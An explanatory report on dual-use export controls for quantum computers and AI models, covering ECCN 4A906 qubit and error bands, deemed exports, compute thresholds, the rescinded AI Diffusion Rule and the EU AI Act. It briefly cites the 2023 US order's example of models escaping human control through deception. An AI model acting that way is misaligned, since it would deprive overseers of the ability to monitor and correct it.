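# How AI and quantum technologies are classified as dual-use, sent to security review, and paused or stopped

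## What dual-use classification, escalation and stopping mean

A dual-use item is a good, program or piece of technical knowledge with both civilian and military or intelligence uses. Governments control trade in these items through export law, which for decades dealt mostly with physical things such as machine tools and nuclear equipment. Artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing came onto the American agenda by name in 2018. *Trading Emerging Technologies* (Jones, 2021) recounts how Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act that year and the Commerce Department asked industry how to define and control fourteen groups of emerging technology, including these two. Since then, governments, companies and research bodies have each developed ways to decide that an AI model or quantum device is sensitive, send it for review and occasionally halt it. They take their terms from export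 law, state secrets law and AI developers' safety policies, and the terms overlap in confusing ways.

### One item, two uses

*“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the American legal definition. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls, and the EAR are its Export Administration Regulations. They define a dual-use item as one that has civil applications and also applications in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* gives the European Union's plainer definition, which covers any item, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. Neither definition settles whether an item needs control. The EAR also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones that the stricter arms regulations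 leave out.

An AI model that finds security flaws in software is dual-use because a program's maintainer can use its report to write a repair, and an attacker can use the same report to write a break-in. Governments faced this problem before AI models could find such flaws. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common control lists for arms and dual-use goods, to add "intrusion software". When the United States tried to write the entry into its own rules, industry objected so strongly that the government withdrew the proposed rules, and in 2017 it negotiated a narrower entry with broad exemptions. Jones attributes much of the dispute to the software's mostly non-military uses. A definition based on what a tool does covers people who repair systems as well as people who break into them.

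Quantum computers are dual-use because a large enough machine could both simulate molecules that ordinary computers cannot and break widely used encryption. It could break encryption by running Shor's algorithm, a method for solving the mathematical problems on which RSA and elliptic-curve encryption rest. Those schemes protect web traffic, private messages, electronic passports and software updates (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). The same machine could do either job with a different program, which leaves little room to permit machines for chemistry while controlling those for codebreaking. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (Hoefler and Troyer, 2026) gives similar requirements for both. Breaking RSA with the common 2048-bit key takes about 1,300 error-corrected qubits (the quantum counterparts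 of bits) and a billion of the most resource-intensive operations. The paper's chemistry problems take about 1,100 qubits and between 50 million and a billion such operations.

Walker-Munro (2025), in *Moving beyond “dual use”*, concludes that the term is of little use for protecting quantum research because every branch of the field has some possible security application, so the label cannot distinguish between them. This criticism of the label seems right, but export officials also use technical thresholds to classify research. Walker-Munro's more serious criticism is that the quantum thresholds are arbitrary or describe machines nobody can yet build.

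### Three meanings of classification

Officials and engineers use "classification" for three separate acts.

Control-list classification means deciding which entry, if any, on a government's published list covers an item. The entries are usually defined by technical thresholds. Each entry on the US Commerce Control List has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The maker of a listed item can advertise it and sell it domestically, because listing does not make the item secret.

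Secrecy classification means marking information so that only cleared people may see it. The 2009 US executive order on classification ranks information by the harm that disclosure could do. Disclosing top secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and disclosing secret information could cause "serious damage". Confidential ranks below both. Only an official with the proper authority can apply these marks, so a company that keeps a discovery to itself has not classified it in this sense.

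Assigning a risk level is the newest practice and is used mainly for AI. A developer or government laboratory tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can carry out a cyberattack unaided, and places it in a tier with matching safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a stricter tier begins. A tier binds only the company that adopted it, unless a law or contract refers to it.

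Classification, escalation and stopping are independent of each other. A model can be in a high risk tier without being on any control list, and anyone with a subscription may be able to use it.

### Exports, licences and deemed exports

BIS's *Export* defines an export first as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, by any means, so e-mailing a file abroad counts. A licence is the government's permission for such a transfer, usually within narrow limits. According to the National Law Review, a BIS licence typically lists the approved items with their ECCNs, the permitted users and destinations, the quantities and the period of validity, and it may add conditions such as reporting requirements.

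Only "a relatively small percentage" of exports need a licence application, according to BIS's *License requirements and exceptions*. Many items are on no list, many listed items need a licence only for a few countries, and standing exceptions cover other transactions. However, most countries with export controls also have what Jones calls "catch-all" rules, which can require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer intends to use it for military purposes or in weapons of mass destruction.

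The law also treats some transfers inside the United States as exports. A firm or university makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology (technical information, such as drawings and process details) or source code to a foreign person in the country. BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from an American accelerator laboratory, lists reading a specification, talking with a colleague and hands-on training as examples of releases. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(B)(1) and ITAR 120.17)*, a foreign researcher in the United States needs no licence to operate a controlled machine but may need one to receive the technology behind it. A visiting physicist can therefore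 run experiments on a controlled quantum computer without a licence, but may need one before the laboratory explains how it built the machine.

### Escalation, pauses and stop orders

Escalation means passing a case to a higher or more specialised authority that must decide before the activity goes ahead. An engineer who tells the legal department about a worrying test result and carries on without waiting for a decision has reported the result but not escalated it.

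A pause is a temporary halt to a defined activity during a review or repair. Anyone in charge of the activity can call a pause and can usually end it. A stop order is a binding government instruction to stop an activity until the government lifts the order or grants a licence. Either can be narrow, such as one that halts foreign access to a model but lets research on it continue.

Classification, escalation and stopping rest on two kinds of rule. A permission-first rule, such as a licence requirement, makes an activity wait until someone approves it. An intervention rule lets the activity continue until someone steps in, which is how most software reaches the public. If officials are slow, a permission-first rule holds up the applicant, who may lose a sale or a year of research over something harmless, while an intervention rule leaves the public exposed to any danger from the activity. An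 intervention rule also depends on somebody noticing the danger while there is still something left to stop.

Governments can move a case from one kind of rule to the other. BIS can send a company an is-informed letter saying that it now needs a licence for stated items or recipients, without publishing a general rule. Shipments the company could previously make without a licence must then wait until it has one. The US order of June 2026 similarly took two AI models that were already in use offline for 18 days.

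### Why the two technologies strain the system differently

A developer mainly protects an AI model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The weights are stored in files that cost next to nothing to copy, and anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model. A stop order can shut down a service that the developer runs on its own machines, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, so an intervention rule is almost by definition too late for published weights.

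The weights are also general-purpose. The same weights can be used to draft letters, write programs and look for security flaws, and no separate part holds the dangerous skill that an exporter could remove. After training ends, users find better ways to prompt the model, connect it to other software, give it more computing time or train it further, which brings out abilities that the first tests missed. A risk level that was right at first can therefore be wrong months later, even if the original weights haven't changed.

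Quantum computers, by contrast, are scarce, bulky and hard to build, so a border official has something to inspect. But Hoefler and Troyer expect customers to use the machines through the cloud, which would let a customer abroad use one that never leaves its building. The uncertainty is how large a machine must be before it is dangerous.

A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures it, and an algorithm such as Shor's manipulates many linked qubits so that measuring them will probably give the right answer. A physical qubit, the single hardware unit, is unreliable. Hoefler and Troyer put its typical error rate near one in 10,000 operations, against about one in 10<sup>18</sup> for a transistor. At that rate, a calculation with a billion operations would have about 100,000 errors. Engineers cannot restart from a saved copy, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied,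 so they encode each logical qubit, the dependable unit, in many physical ones and correct errors as the calculation runs. Hoefler and Troyer assume a useful machine would need roughly a million physical qubits.

The hardware of late 2026 is far smaller. In November IBM (2026) announced its next processor, Nighthawk r3, which will have 520 physical qubits, according to the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch in *IBM、520量子ビットの次世代量子プロセッサー「IBM Quantum Nighthawk r3」を発表* (2026), and IBM plans to join two of them in 2027. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, describes a run by IBM and the University of Chicago on 70 logical qubits with 2,415 two-qubit operations, a task beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers. That is a real advance, but the method in the underlying paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), detects errors and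 discards the runs that show them. Enough clean runs remain after a few thousand operations, but hardly any would after a billion. Quantinuum has meanwhile reached a failure rate of 0.0005 percent, as Hughes (2026) reports in *A new record in quantum error correction*, while Hoefler and Troyer's attack on RSA needs error rates below one in 10<sup>13</sup>. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap of more than seven powers of ten is large enough to allow for that. IBM's target for 2029 is about 200 logical qubits, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* (2026).

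Quantum computers are getting larger while estimates of the size needed to break encryption are falling. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) lists an estimate of 20 million physical qubits and eight hours for breaking RSA-2048, and describes present machines as far from a serious threat. Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimate that breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption would take fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits and a matter of minutes. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) explores designs for the same task with 10,000 to 26,000 qubits made of single atoms. For RSA-2048, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, using a type of qubit that suppresses one kind of error in the hardware. These designs assume different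 devices, and nobody has built any of them at the necessary size, so they can't be ranked by qubit count alone. Still, a control threshold that looked cautious when the estimate was 20 million qubits looks much less cautious at 20,000, and most of that reduction came from published papers. Babbush and colleagues accordingly withheld their attack program and published their estimate with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the program exists without seeing it.

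AI may also be starting to threaten encryption, which is the main danger of quantum computers. On 2 December 2026, three US cybersecurity agencies, including the National Security Agency, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Unreleased models had found the weaknesses, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and the experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, knew of no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Outsiders can hardly judge the threat because neither the agencies nor the companies have named the affected systems, as Lynn (2026) notes in *What's With The Sudden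 Sense Of Urgency About 'Q-Day'?* This matters for classification because a review that begins only at export or release would have started after these unreleased models made their discoveries.

### From classification to resumption

Most cases don't go through the whole process. For example, if a listed item is going to a country for which no export licence is needed, the process usually ends at the first step. The full process runs roughly as follows.

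1. The maker or exporter classifies the item against the control list. An AI developer may also test the model and assign it a risk level.
2. Someone flags the case, perhaps because the item crosses a threshold, the buyer looks doubtful, a foreign colleague needs the technical details or a test gives an alarming result.
3. Reviewers examine the item, its likely users and the harm it could do. Meanwhile the activity waits or continues, depending on which kind of rule applies.
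4. The responsible authority decides. Reviewers who disagree, or who lack the power to settle the matter, escalate it.
5. The company or the government restricts the activity if the decision calls for it, through licence conditions, narrower access, a pause or a stop order.
6. The activity resumes once the repair passes its tests, the licence arrives or the government lifts its order. Sometimes none of these happens, and the halt becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

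## How export control lists classify quantum computers

The company that wants to export a quantum computer normally classifies it. In the United States, the company compares its machine with ECCN 4A906, an entry that BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added. The rule took effect on 6 September 2024, the day it was published, before public comment. In the code, 4 stands for computers and A for equipment. If the last three digits are between 900 and 979, the United States shares the control with some other countries, but no multilateral export regime has adopted it.

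### Working through entry 4A906

The exporter first checks the type of machine. The entry covers gate-based computers, which apply a sequence of operations to their qubits, and measurement-based computers, which measure qubits linked in advance. It excludes annealers, in which the qubits settle towards a low-energy state that encodes the answer to an optimisation problem. This exclusion applies even to D-Wave's Advantage2, which has more than 4,000 qubits. It makes sense if the worry is encryption, because annealers cannot run Shor's algorithm.

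Next the exporter counts physical qubits, but only those that meet three conditions.

- **Fully controlled:** the operator can calibrate the qubit, set its starting state, apply operations to it and read it out, as necessary.
- **Connected:** the machine can perform a two-qubit operation between any pair of working qubits. They needn't be neighbours, since many chips can pass a quantum state along a chain of qubits until it reaches the right one.
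- **Working:** the qubit performs general-purpose quantum computation to the accuracy in the system's specification. A dead qubit on a chip doesn't count.

These conditions can greatly reduce the number of qubits that count. In 2025 physicists at Caltech reported an array of 6,100 atomic qubits, three times the number in the entry's top band. They had shown good control of single qubits but had not performed two-qubit operations across the array, so the array, assessed as a computer, would have had no connected qubits to count.

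The last measurement is the C-NOT error. A controlled-NOT, or C-NOT, flips one qubit only if another is 1. The entry uses the average error of this operation between neighbouring physical qubits, before any error correction. Because it is an average, neither the worst pair of qubits nor one very good pair determines on its own whether a machine is on the list.

A computer falls under 4A906 if its error is at or below the limit for its number of qubits.

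| Fully controlled, connected and working physical qubits | Highest C-NOT error at which the entry applies |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 to 199 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 200 to 349 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 350 to 499 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 500 to 699 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 700 to 1,099 | 5 in 1,000 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 6 in 1,000 |
| 2,000 or more | No limit: the entry applies at any error rate |

Export controls cover larger quantum computers even at higher error rates because these machines have spare qubits for correcting errors. According to BIS, the error rate a machine can tolerate rises with its size and levels off at about 1 in 100 once it has around 2,000 qubits. BIS uses both qubit count and error rate because either alone would be misleading. A small machine with low error rates may be easier to enlarge than a bigger one with high error rates.

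The bands appear to have stayed the same since 2024. Base's *ECCN 4A906*, an unofficial reference copy, lists all eight with their original numbers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) is the most recent big change to the regulations, and its summary deals with chips and the data centres that use them.

### What two more qubits change

A computer with 98 qubits and a C-NOT error of 8 in 10,000 falls in the first band, where the limit is 1 in 10,000. Its error is eight times the limit, so it is not on the list. With two more qubits and the same error, it would be on the list, because the limit at 100 qubits is 1 in 1,000, or 10 in 10,000. The exporter would then need a licence for every foreign destination unless an exception applied.

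The two extra qubits also determine whether the machine's parts are controlled. Paragraphs b and c of the entry cover qubit chips, control components and measuring devices "specially designed" for a listed computer. They cover a chip made for the 100-qubit machine, and the software and technology for producing it, but not a chip made only for the 98-qubit machine.

Quantinuum's published specification for Helios, a trapped-ion computer launched in November 2025, gives 98 qubits and an average two-qubit error of 7.9 in 10,000. A few single-qubit operations turn the machine's basic two-qubit operation into a C-NOT, and their errors are about thirty times smaller, so the C-NOT error should be close to the published figure. On these figures, the computer paragraph of 4A906 does not cover Helios. It would cover a version with 100 qubits and the same accuracy. It would also cover the present machine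 if Quantinuum cut the error to 1 in 10,000, and better calibration or control might achieve some of that reduction. An exporter therefore has to repeat the classification after an upgrade.

The error limit rises tenfold at 100 qubits, the steepest step in the table. At each later step up to 2,000 qubits, it at most doubles. As a result, the list can include one computer and leave out another that is better for most purposes. A 100-qubit computer with an error of 10 in 10,000 is listed, but a 99-qubit computer with an error of 2 in 10,000 is not. The unlisted computer can perform about 5,000 two-qubit operations for each error it makes, compared with about 1,000 for the listed one.

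Larger machines are listed even at much higher error rates. IBM's Nighthawk r3 has 520 physical qubits. If all of them work, it will fall in the band from 500 to 699 and be listed at any average error up to 4 in 1,000, forty times the limit for a machine of 99 qubits.

### Equipment, materials, software and technology

The September 2024 rule also listed much of what a company needs to build a quantum computer. Several of these entries have their own thresholds, so an item can be on the list even if the computer it is used in is not.

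| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A901 | Chips designed to operate at 4.5 kelvin or below (4.5 degrees above absolute zero), and amplifiers that pick up very weak signals from qubits |
| 3A904 | Cooling systems rated for at least 600 microwatts of cooling power at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours, and certain two-stage coolers |
| 3B904 | Equipment for testing chips on the wafer at very low temperatures |
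| 3C907, 3C908, 3C909 | Silicon and germanium enriched in isotopes that have no nuclear spin, for making spin-based qubits |
| 3D901, 3E901 | Software and technology for developing or producing items in the entries above (the software entry covers only the amplifiers and the wafer testers) |
| 4D906, 4E906 | Software and technology for developing or producing the components in paragraphs b and c of 4A906 |

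BIS gives an engineering reason for listing each item. For example, superconducting processors typically operate at 0.02 kelvin or below, while their control electronics usually sit outside the refrigerator. The cables connecting the electronics to the qubits become a serious obstacle as the number of qubits grows. The rule lists control chips that work in the cold because they remove the need for many of these cables.

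The cooling entry is harder to apply fairly. Large refrigerators tend to go to builders of large quantum computers and small ones to basic research, but BIS concedes that the distinction "is not clear-cut". A university may buy a powerful refrigerator for a particle physics experiment, and it is the same listed item that a quantum computing company buys. The isotope entries are easier to apply because sellers already ship enriched silicon and germanium with certificates of their isotopic content, which an exporter can compare with the threshold.

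Entry 4D906 covers software for making the hardware, but not the programs that customers run on the finished machine. It therefore would not cover a program for Shor's algorithm, although other entries, such as those for code-breaking tools, might.

### Foreign colleagues inside the United States

A company that explains listed quantum technology to a foreign engineer in Colorado makes a deemed export. The 2024 rule removes the licence requirement for most nationalities, so the company needs no licence if the engineer is Canadian or Indian. The requirement remains for people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residence is in Country Group D:1 or D:5, the American lists of countries that raise national security concerns or are under a US arms embargo, both of which include China and Russia.

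The second stage gives nearly all of those people permission in advance. A general licence, which nobody has to apply for, lets employers share quantum software and technology with any of them who are not on one of the government's lists of restricted parties. A separate exclusion covers employees and contractors who were already in their jobs on 6 September 2024.

In return, *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports* (eCFR, as in force in June 2026) requires the employer to describe the technology released and give the same personal information as a licence application. The report for each calendar year is due by 1 February. When such a person leaves the company or university, the employer has 30 days to report the departure and, if it knows, whether the person is going to work in a D:1 or D:5 country.

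BIS attributed this leniency to a shortage of skilled people. Temporary residents receive more than half of the quantum-related degrees that American universities award, and the agency expected a licence requirement to be "devastating" to future progress. It can still require a licence for a particular person whose access raises concern, and it asked the public what would happen if it withdrew the general licence. The American Institute of Physics reported that the general licence covers even nationals of countries under arms embargoes. In effect, the government accepted that some people would take knowledge abroad, in exchange for knowing who has it.

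### How the thresholds came to be shared

New dual-use controls usually start in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keeps common control lists. Adding an item requires consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Each state then writes the agreed items into its own law. Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have found it very hard to get new controls adopted.

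Several countries got around this obstacle by negotiating among themselves and then adopting matching national controls. Spain issued an order in May 2023 and France in February 2024. Britain's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* came into force in April 2024, and Denmark changed its export law that June. The United States acted relatively late. By the time it published its rule, several "like-minded countries", as BIS called them, had new controls of their own, and BIS said it expected more. American law still requires the government to seek multilateral adoption, so the parallel controls are in principle a stopgap.

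In 2024, researchers noticed that country after country had set its limit at 34 qubits. The negotiations were private, which made the number look stranger than it perhaps was. *multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export*, a blog post on a New Scientist report, says the magazine asked the British government to explain the limit and it refused on security grounds. The American rule of September 2024 gave a partial explanation. BIS had determined that a near-term generation of machines would reach 34 qubits at the stated error rates, and that this represented "a high level of technological sophistication". That explains why the limit is somewhere near the frontier of the time, but not why it is 34 rather than 30 or 40.

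Once a partner country has adopted an equivalent control on an item, American exporters can ship that item there without applying for a licence, under an exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC). By 2 December 2024, BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) listed 14 foreign partners for quantum computers: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia and Spain.

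The exception applies item by item. Only six of the 14 countries qualified for listed cooling systems, and only five for the enriched silicon and germanium. An American firm could send a listed quantum computer to France without a licence but needed a licence to sell a French laboratory the refrigerator on its own. The regulation adopts one dated version of the table. BIS's *Implemented Export Control (IEC)* (2024), as it stood on 6 December, still referred to the 17 September version, which predates the addition of Norway, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia, so an exporter has to check which version the regulation currently adopts.

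For countries outside the circle, BIS reviews licence applications by destination. It presumes approval for a wider set of allies and partners, presumes denial for D:1 and D:5 countries, and judges the rest case by case. South Korea, a close ally, was not in the table in December 2024, so an export there needed a licence, which BIS would probably grant.

In 2026, Britain still controls quantum computers through national legislation, with the same lower limit of 34 qubits. EU members at first relied on a clause in EU law that allows national controls for public security, so a machine might need a licence in Spain but not in a neighbouring state. In November 2025, without waiting for Wassenaar, the EU added quantum computers and related equipment to its common dual-use list, which applies to all 27 members. The EU's general authorisation EU001 lets companies export most listed items to a few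 close partners without an individual licence. *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the industry group QuIC wants faster licensing and the use of EU001 for exports to South Korea.

### What the thresholds measure

The lowest thresholds in the table have little to do with computing power. To simulate 34 qubits exactly, an ordinary computer has to store about 17 billion (2<sup>34</sup>) complex numbers. At 16 bytes each, they take up roughly 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server, and the simulation has no quantum errors. A buyer who wanted only the calculations would have no reason to smuggle a 34-qubit machine, so the case for listing it has to rest on what a rival could learn by taking it apart.

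Code-breaking requires far more. The surface code, the best-studied method of error correction, spreads each logical qubit over a square patch of physical ones. A common rule of thumb for its error rate is

p<sub>L</sub> ≈ 0.1 × (p / 0.01)<sup>(d + 1)/2</sup>

where p<sub>L</sub> is the error rate of the logical qubit, p that of the physical operations, and d the width of the patch, which contains 2d² − 1 physical qubits. If p is below 0.01, a wider patch gives a better logical qubit. If p is above 0.01, widening the patch makes matters worse.

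Hoefler and Troyer's attack on RSA-2048 uses 1,300 logical qubits with error rates below 1 in 10<sup>13</sup>. By this rule, it would need machines of the following sizes, not counting the extra qubits needed for the hardest operations.

| C-NOT error | Patch width d | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits for 1,300 logical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 79 | 12,481 | about 16 million |
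| 1 in 1,000 | 23 | 1,057 | about 1.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 241 | about 310,000 |

Cutting the physical error rate fiftyfold shrinks the machine needed by a similar factor, so BIS was right to measure the quality of qubits as well as their number. The table also shows that 4A906 is far from a test of code-breaking ability. A computer with 2,000 qubits is on the list whatever its error rate, but it could not hold even one logical qubit of the necessary quality at 5 errors in 1,000, though it could hold eight at 1 in 10,000.

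Newer methods of error correction need fewer physical qubits than the surface code, but so far the code-breaking designs that use them still fall within the entry's fixed limits. The smallest of the recent designs, for breaking elliptic-curve encryption with atomic qubits, uses about 10,000 physical qubits, five times the number at which the entry applies regardless of error rate. To fall outside the entry, a code-breaking machine would need far fewer qubits than that and an error rate above the limit for its band, which would make error correction harder. By current estimates, the entry also covers computers much too small to break codes, but a security control that applies too early is safer than one that applies too late.

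Better error correction weakens the entry in a different way, because the C-NOT error refers to uncorrected physical operations. A manufacturer can make a machine far more useful by improving its correction software, and the classification will stay the same as long as the hardware does. Quantinuum's record failure rate is one-twentieth of the strictest limit in the table, but it doesn't count because the company achieved it with error correction. Walker-Munro's complaint that the thresholds describe machines nobody can build is now much weaker at the lower end, where Helios is two qubits short of the threshold.

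The larger gap is remote use, because entry 4A906 covers only the machine and its parts. Sanctions or other rules may bar particular foreign customers from renting time on a computer in the United States, but the qubit bands don't apply to rentals. BIS has begun to address the same problem for AI chips with a November 2026 rule that restricts chip exports to overseas data centres supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in embargoed countries. Entry 4A906 has no comparable restriction based on who uses a quantum computer. This hardly matters for now, since no machine available for rent can break modern encryption, but once one can, controlling who uses it will matter more than controlling its export.

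### Simple limits and their cost to research

The best argument for counting physical qubits is that it is practical. Manufacturers already publish the number of qubits and the two-qubit error because customers ask for them. An exporter can therefore classify a machine from its data sheet, and an official can check the result. 15 governments can also agree that they control the same machines, which allows trade among them without licences.

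Logical qubits would be a more relevant measure, but they are a poor legal unit at present. Their number depends on the operator's choice of error-correcting code and on what failure rate is acceptable, so one machine can offer many weak logical qubits or a few strong ones. For instance, the 70 logical qubits in the run by IBM and the University of Chicago are hardly comparable with the 1,300 that an attack on RSA requires. If a limit were written in logical qubits, exporters could pick the definition that suited them. Revising the present numbers every year or two looks more practical, and the jump at 100 qubits would be a good place to start.

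Researchers object that these early limits burden them now, while the danger is still years away. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, had to alert its scientists to more than a dozen control list entries covering computers, equipment, materials, software and technology. A group that never exports a computer may still have to classify an amplifier it lends to a colleague abroad, or report a new postdoctoral researcher from China.

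Nobody seems to have measured this burden properly. BIS estimated that the whole 2024 rule, including its semiconductor and 3D-printing controls, would add 800 submissions. At BIS's figure of about half an hour per licence application, that is about 400 hours of paperwork, which is trivial for an industry. But the estimate leaves out the time people spend deciding whether they need to apply, the wait for an answer, and the collaborations they drop to avoid the process. The industry's evidence is no better. Ivezic points out that QuIC's paper asking for faster European licences has no data on how long licences take.

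## How AI models are classified: training compute, capability and model weights

An exporter can usually classify a quantum computer from its data sheet, but no comparable measurement shows how dangerous an AI model is. Rule-makers have instead relied on four criteria: the amount of computing used to train the model, its abilities in tests, whether the developer has published its weights, and the developer's size. A model can look sensitive by one of these criteria but not by the other three.

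### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the language models behind chatbots, engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, typically a word or part of a word. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active ones. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to correct it.

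A model with one trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

This is just over 10<sup>26</sup>, the usual threshold in American rules. With 100 billion active parameters and the same text, the total would be about 10<sup>25</sup>, the threshold in the European Union (EU).

Officials can apply a training compute threshold before a model exists, which is its main advantage over testing the model's abilities. A developer has to plan its training compute before it reserves the chips, so officials can learn months ahead that a model will cross the threshold.

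A law also has to define which operations count as training, which is harder than the formula suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the computing that another model used to write training text, or the computing that engineers repeat after a run fails. They also cite industry estimates that post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour, takes 10 to 20 percent of the total. If the first stage takes 8.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and post-training makes up 20 percent of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the model exceeds the American threshold only if post-training counts.

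### From the 2023 order to entry 4E091

President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. A model also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

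The definition combined size with ability, which made it hard to apply to a model still in training. The order therefore used compute until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They had to tell the government about their training plans, protection of the weights and safety tests, but they didn't need its permission to continue. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

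A week earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold into export law. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091 for model weights. BIS chose the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Competitors can often find a model's basic design and supporting code in public documents or reconstruct them, but they need a large cluster of advanced chips to train equally good weights.

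An exporter could classify its own model or ask BIS for guidance, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). It would have worked through these questions:

1. **Did training take at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations?** If not, the entry did not apply.
2. **Had the developer published the weights?** If so, the entry did not apply, because American export rules exclude published technology and software.
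3. **Was the model weaker than the best open-weight model?** If so, its weights needed no licence, since anyone could already download something better.
4. **Had the developer built it from an open-weight model?** According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the entry then applied only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 percent of the operations behind the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

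The two numbers in the last question match because 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> is a quarter of 10<sup>26</sup>. The percentage would have mattered only once an open-weight model passed 10<sup>26</sup>, and nobody knew of one in January 2025, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025).

Exporting listed weights to any country required a licence. Companies from 18 allied and partner countries were exempt if they stored the weights securely, while BIS would by default deny licences for companies from anywhere else. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad if the developer used advanced chips under American export control, so a foreign company could need an American licence for a model it had trained in its own country.

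None of this took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally rescinded it in the November 2026 chip rule, which took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rescission presumably also removed entry 4E091, which the original rule had created. The government still restricts access to chips but has no public threshold for finished models.

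The delay made the legal position strange in June 2026, when the government restricted two of Anthropic's models. The regulations still contained an entry for large closed models, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes both models as previously free of export controls. The article concludes that the Commerce Department most likely used its power to send an is-informed letter instead of relying on that entry.

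### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold one-tenth as high, but crossing it has milder consequences. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can then try to show that the model does not pose such a risk.

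The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. Developers of designated models must test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents, but they do not need a licence to release or export the models. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

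The Act also resolves some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about how to count training compute. The total includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training data if the developer does either to improve the model before release. The presumption still applies if the developer publishes the weights, although publishing them exempted a model from 4E091.

### When training becomes more efficient

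A compute threshold is fixed, but the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. The model in the earlier example took 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If a developer finds a way to match its capability with a third as many, the new model takes 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and falls below the American threshold.

| Threefold efficiency gains | Operations for the same ability | At least 10<sup>26</sup>? | More than 10<sup>25</sup>? |
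|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes |
| One | 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | Yes |
| Two | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | Yes |
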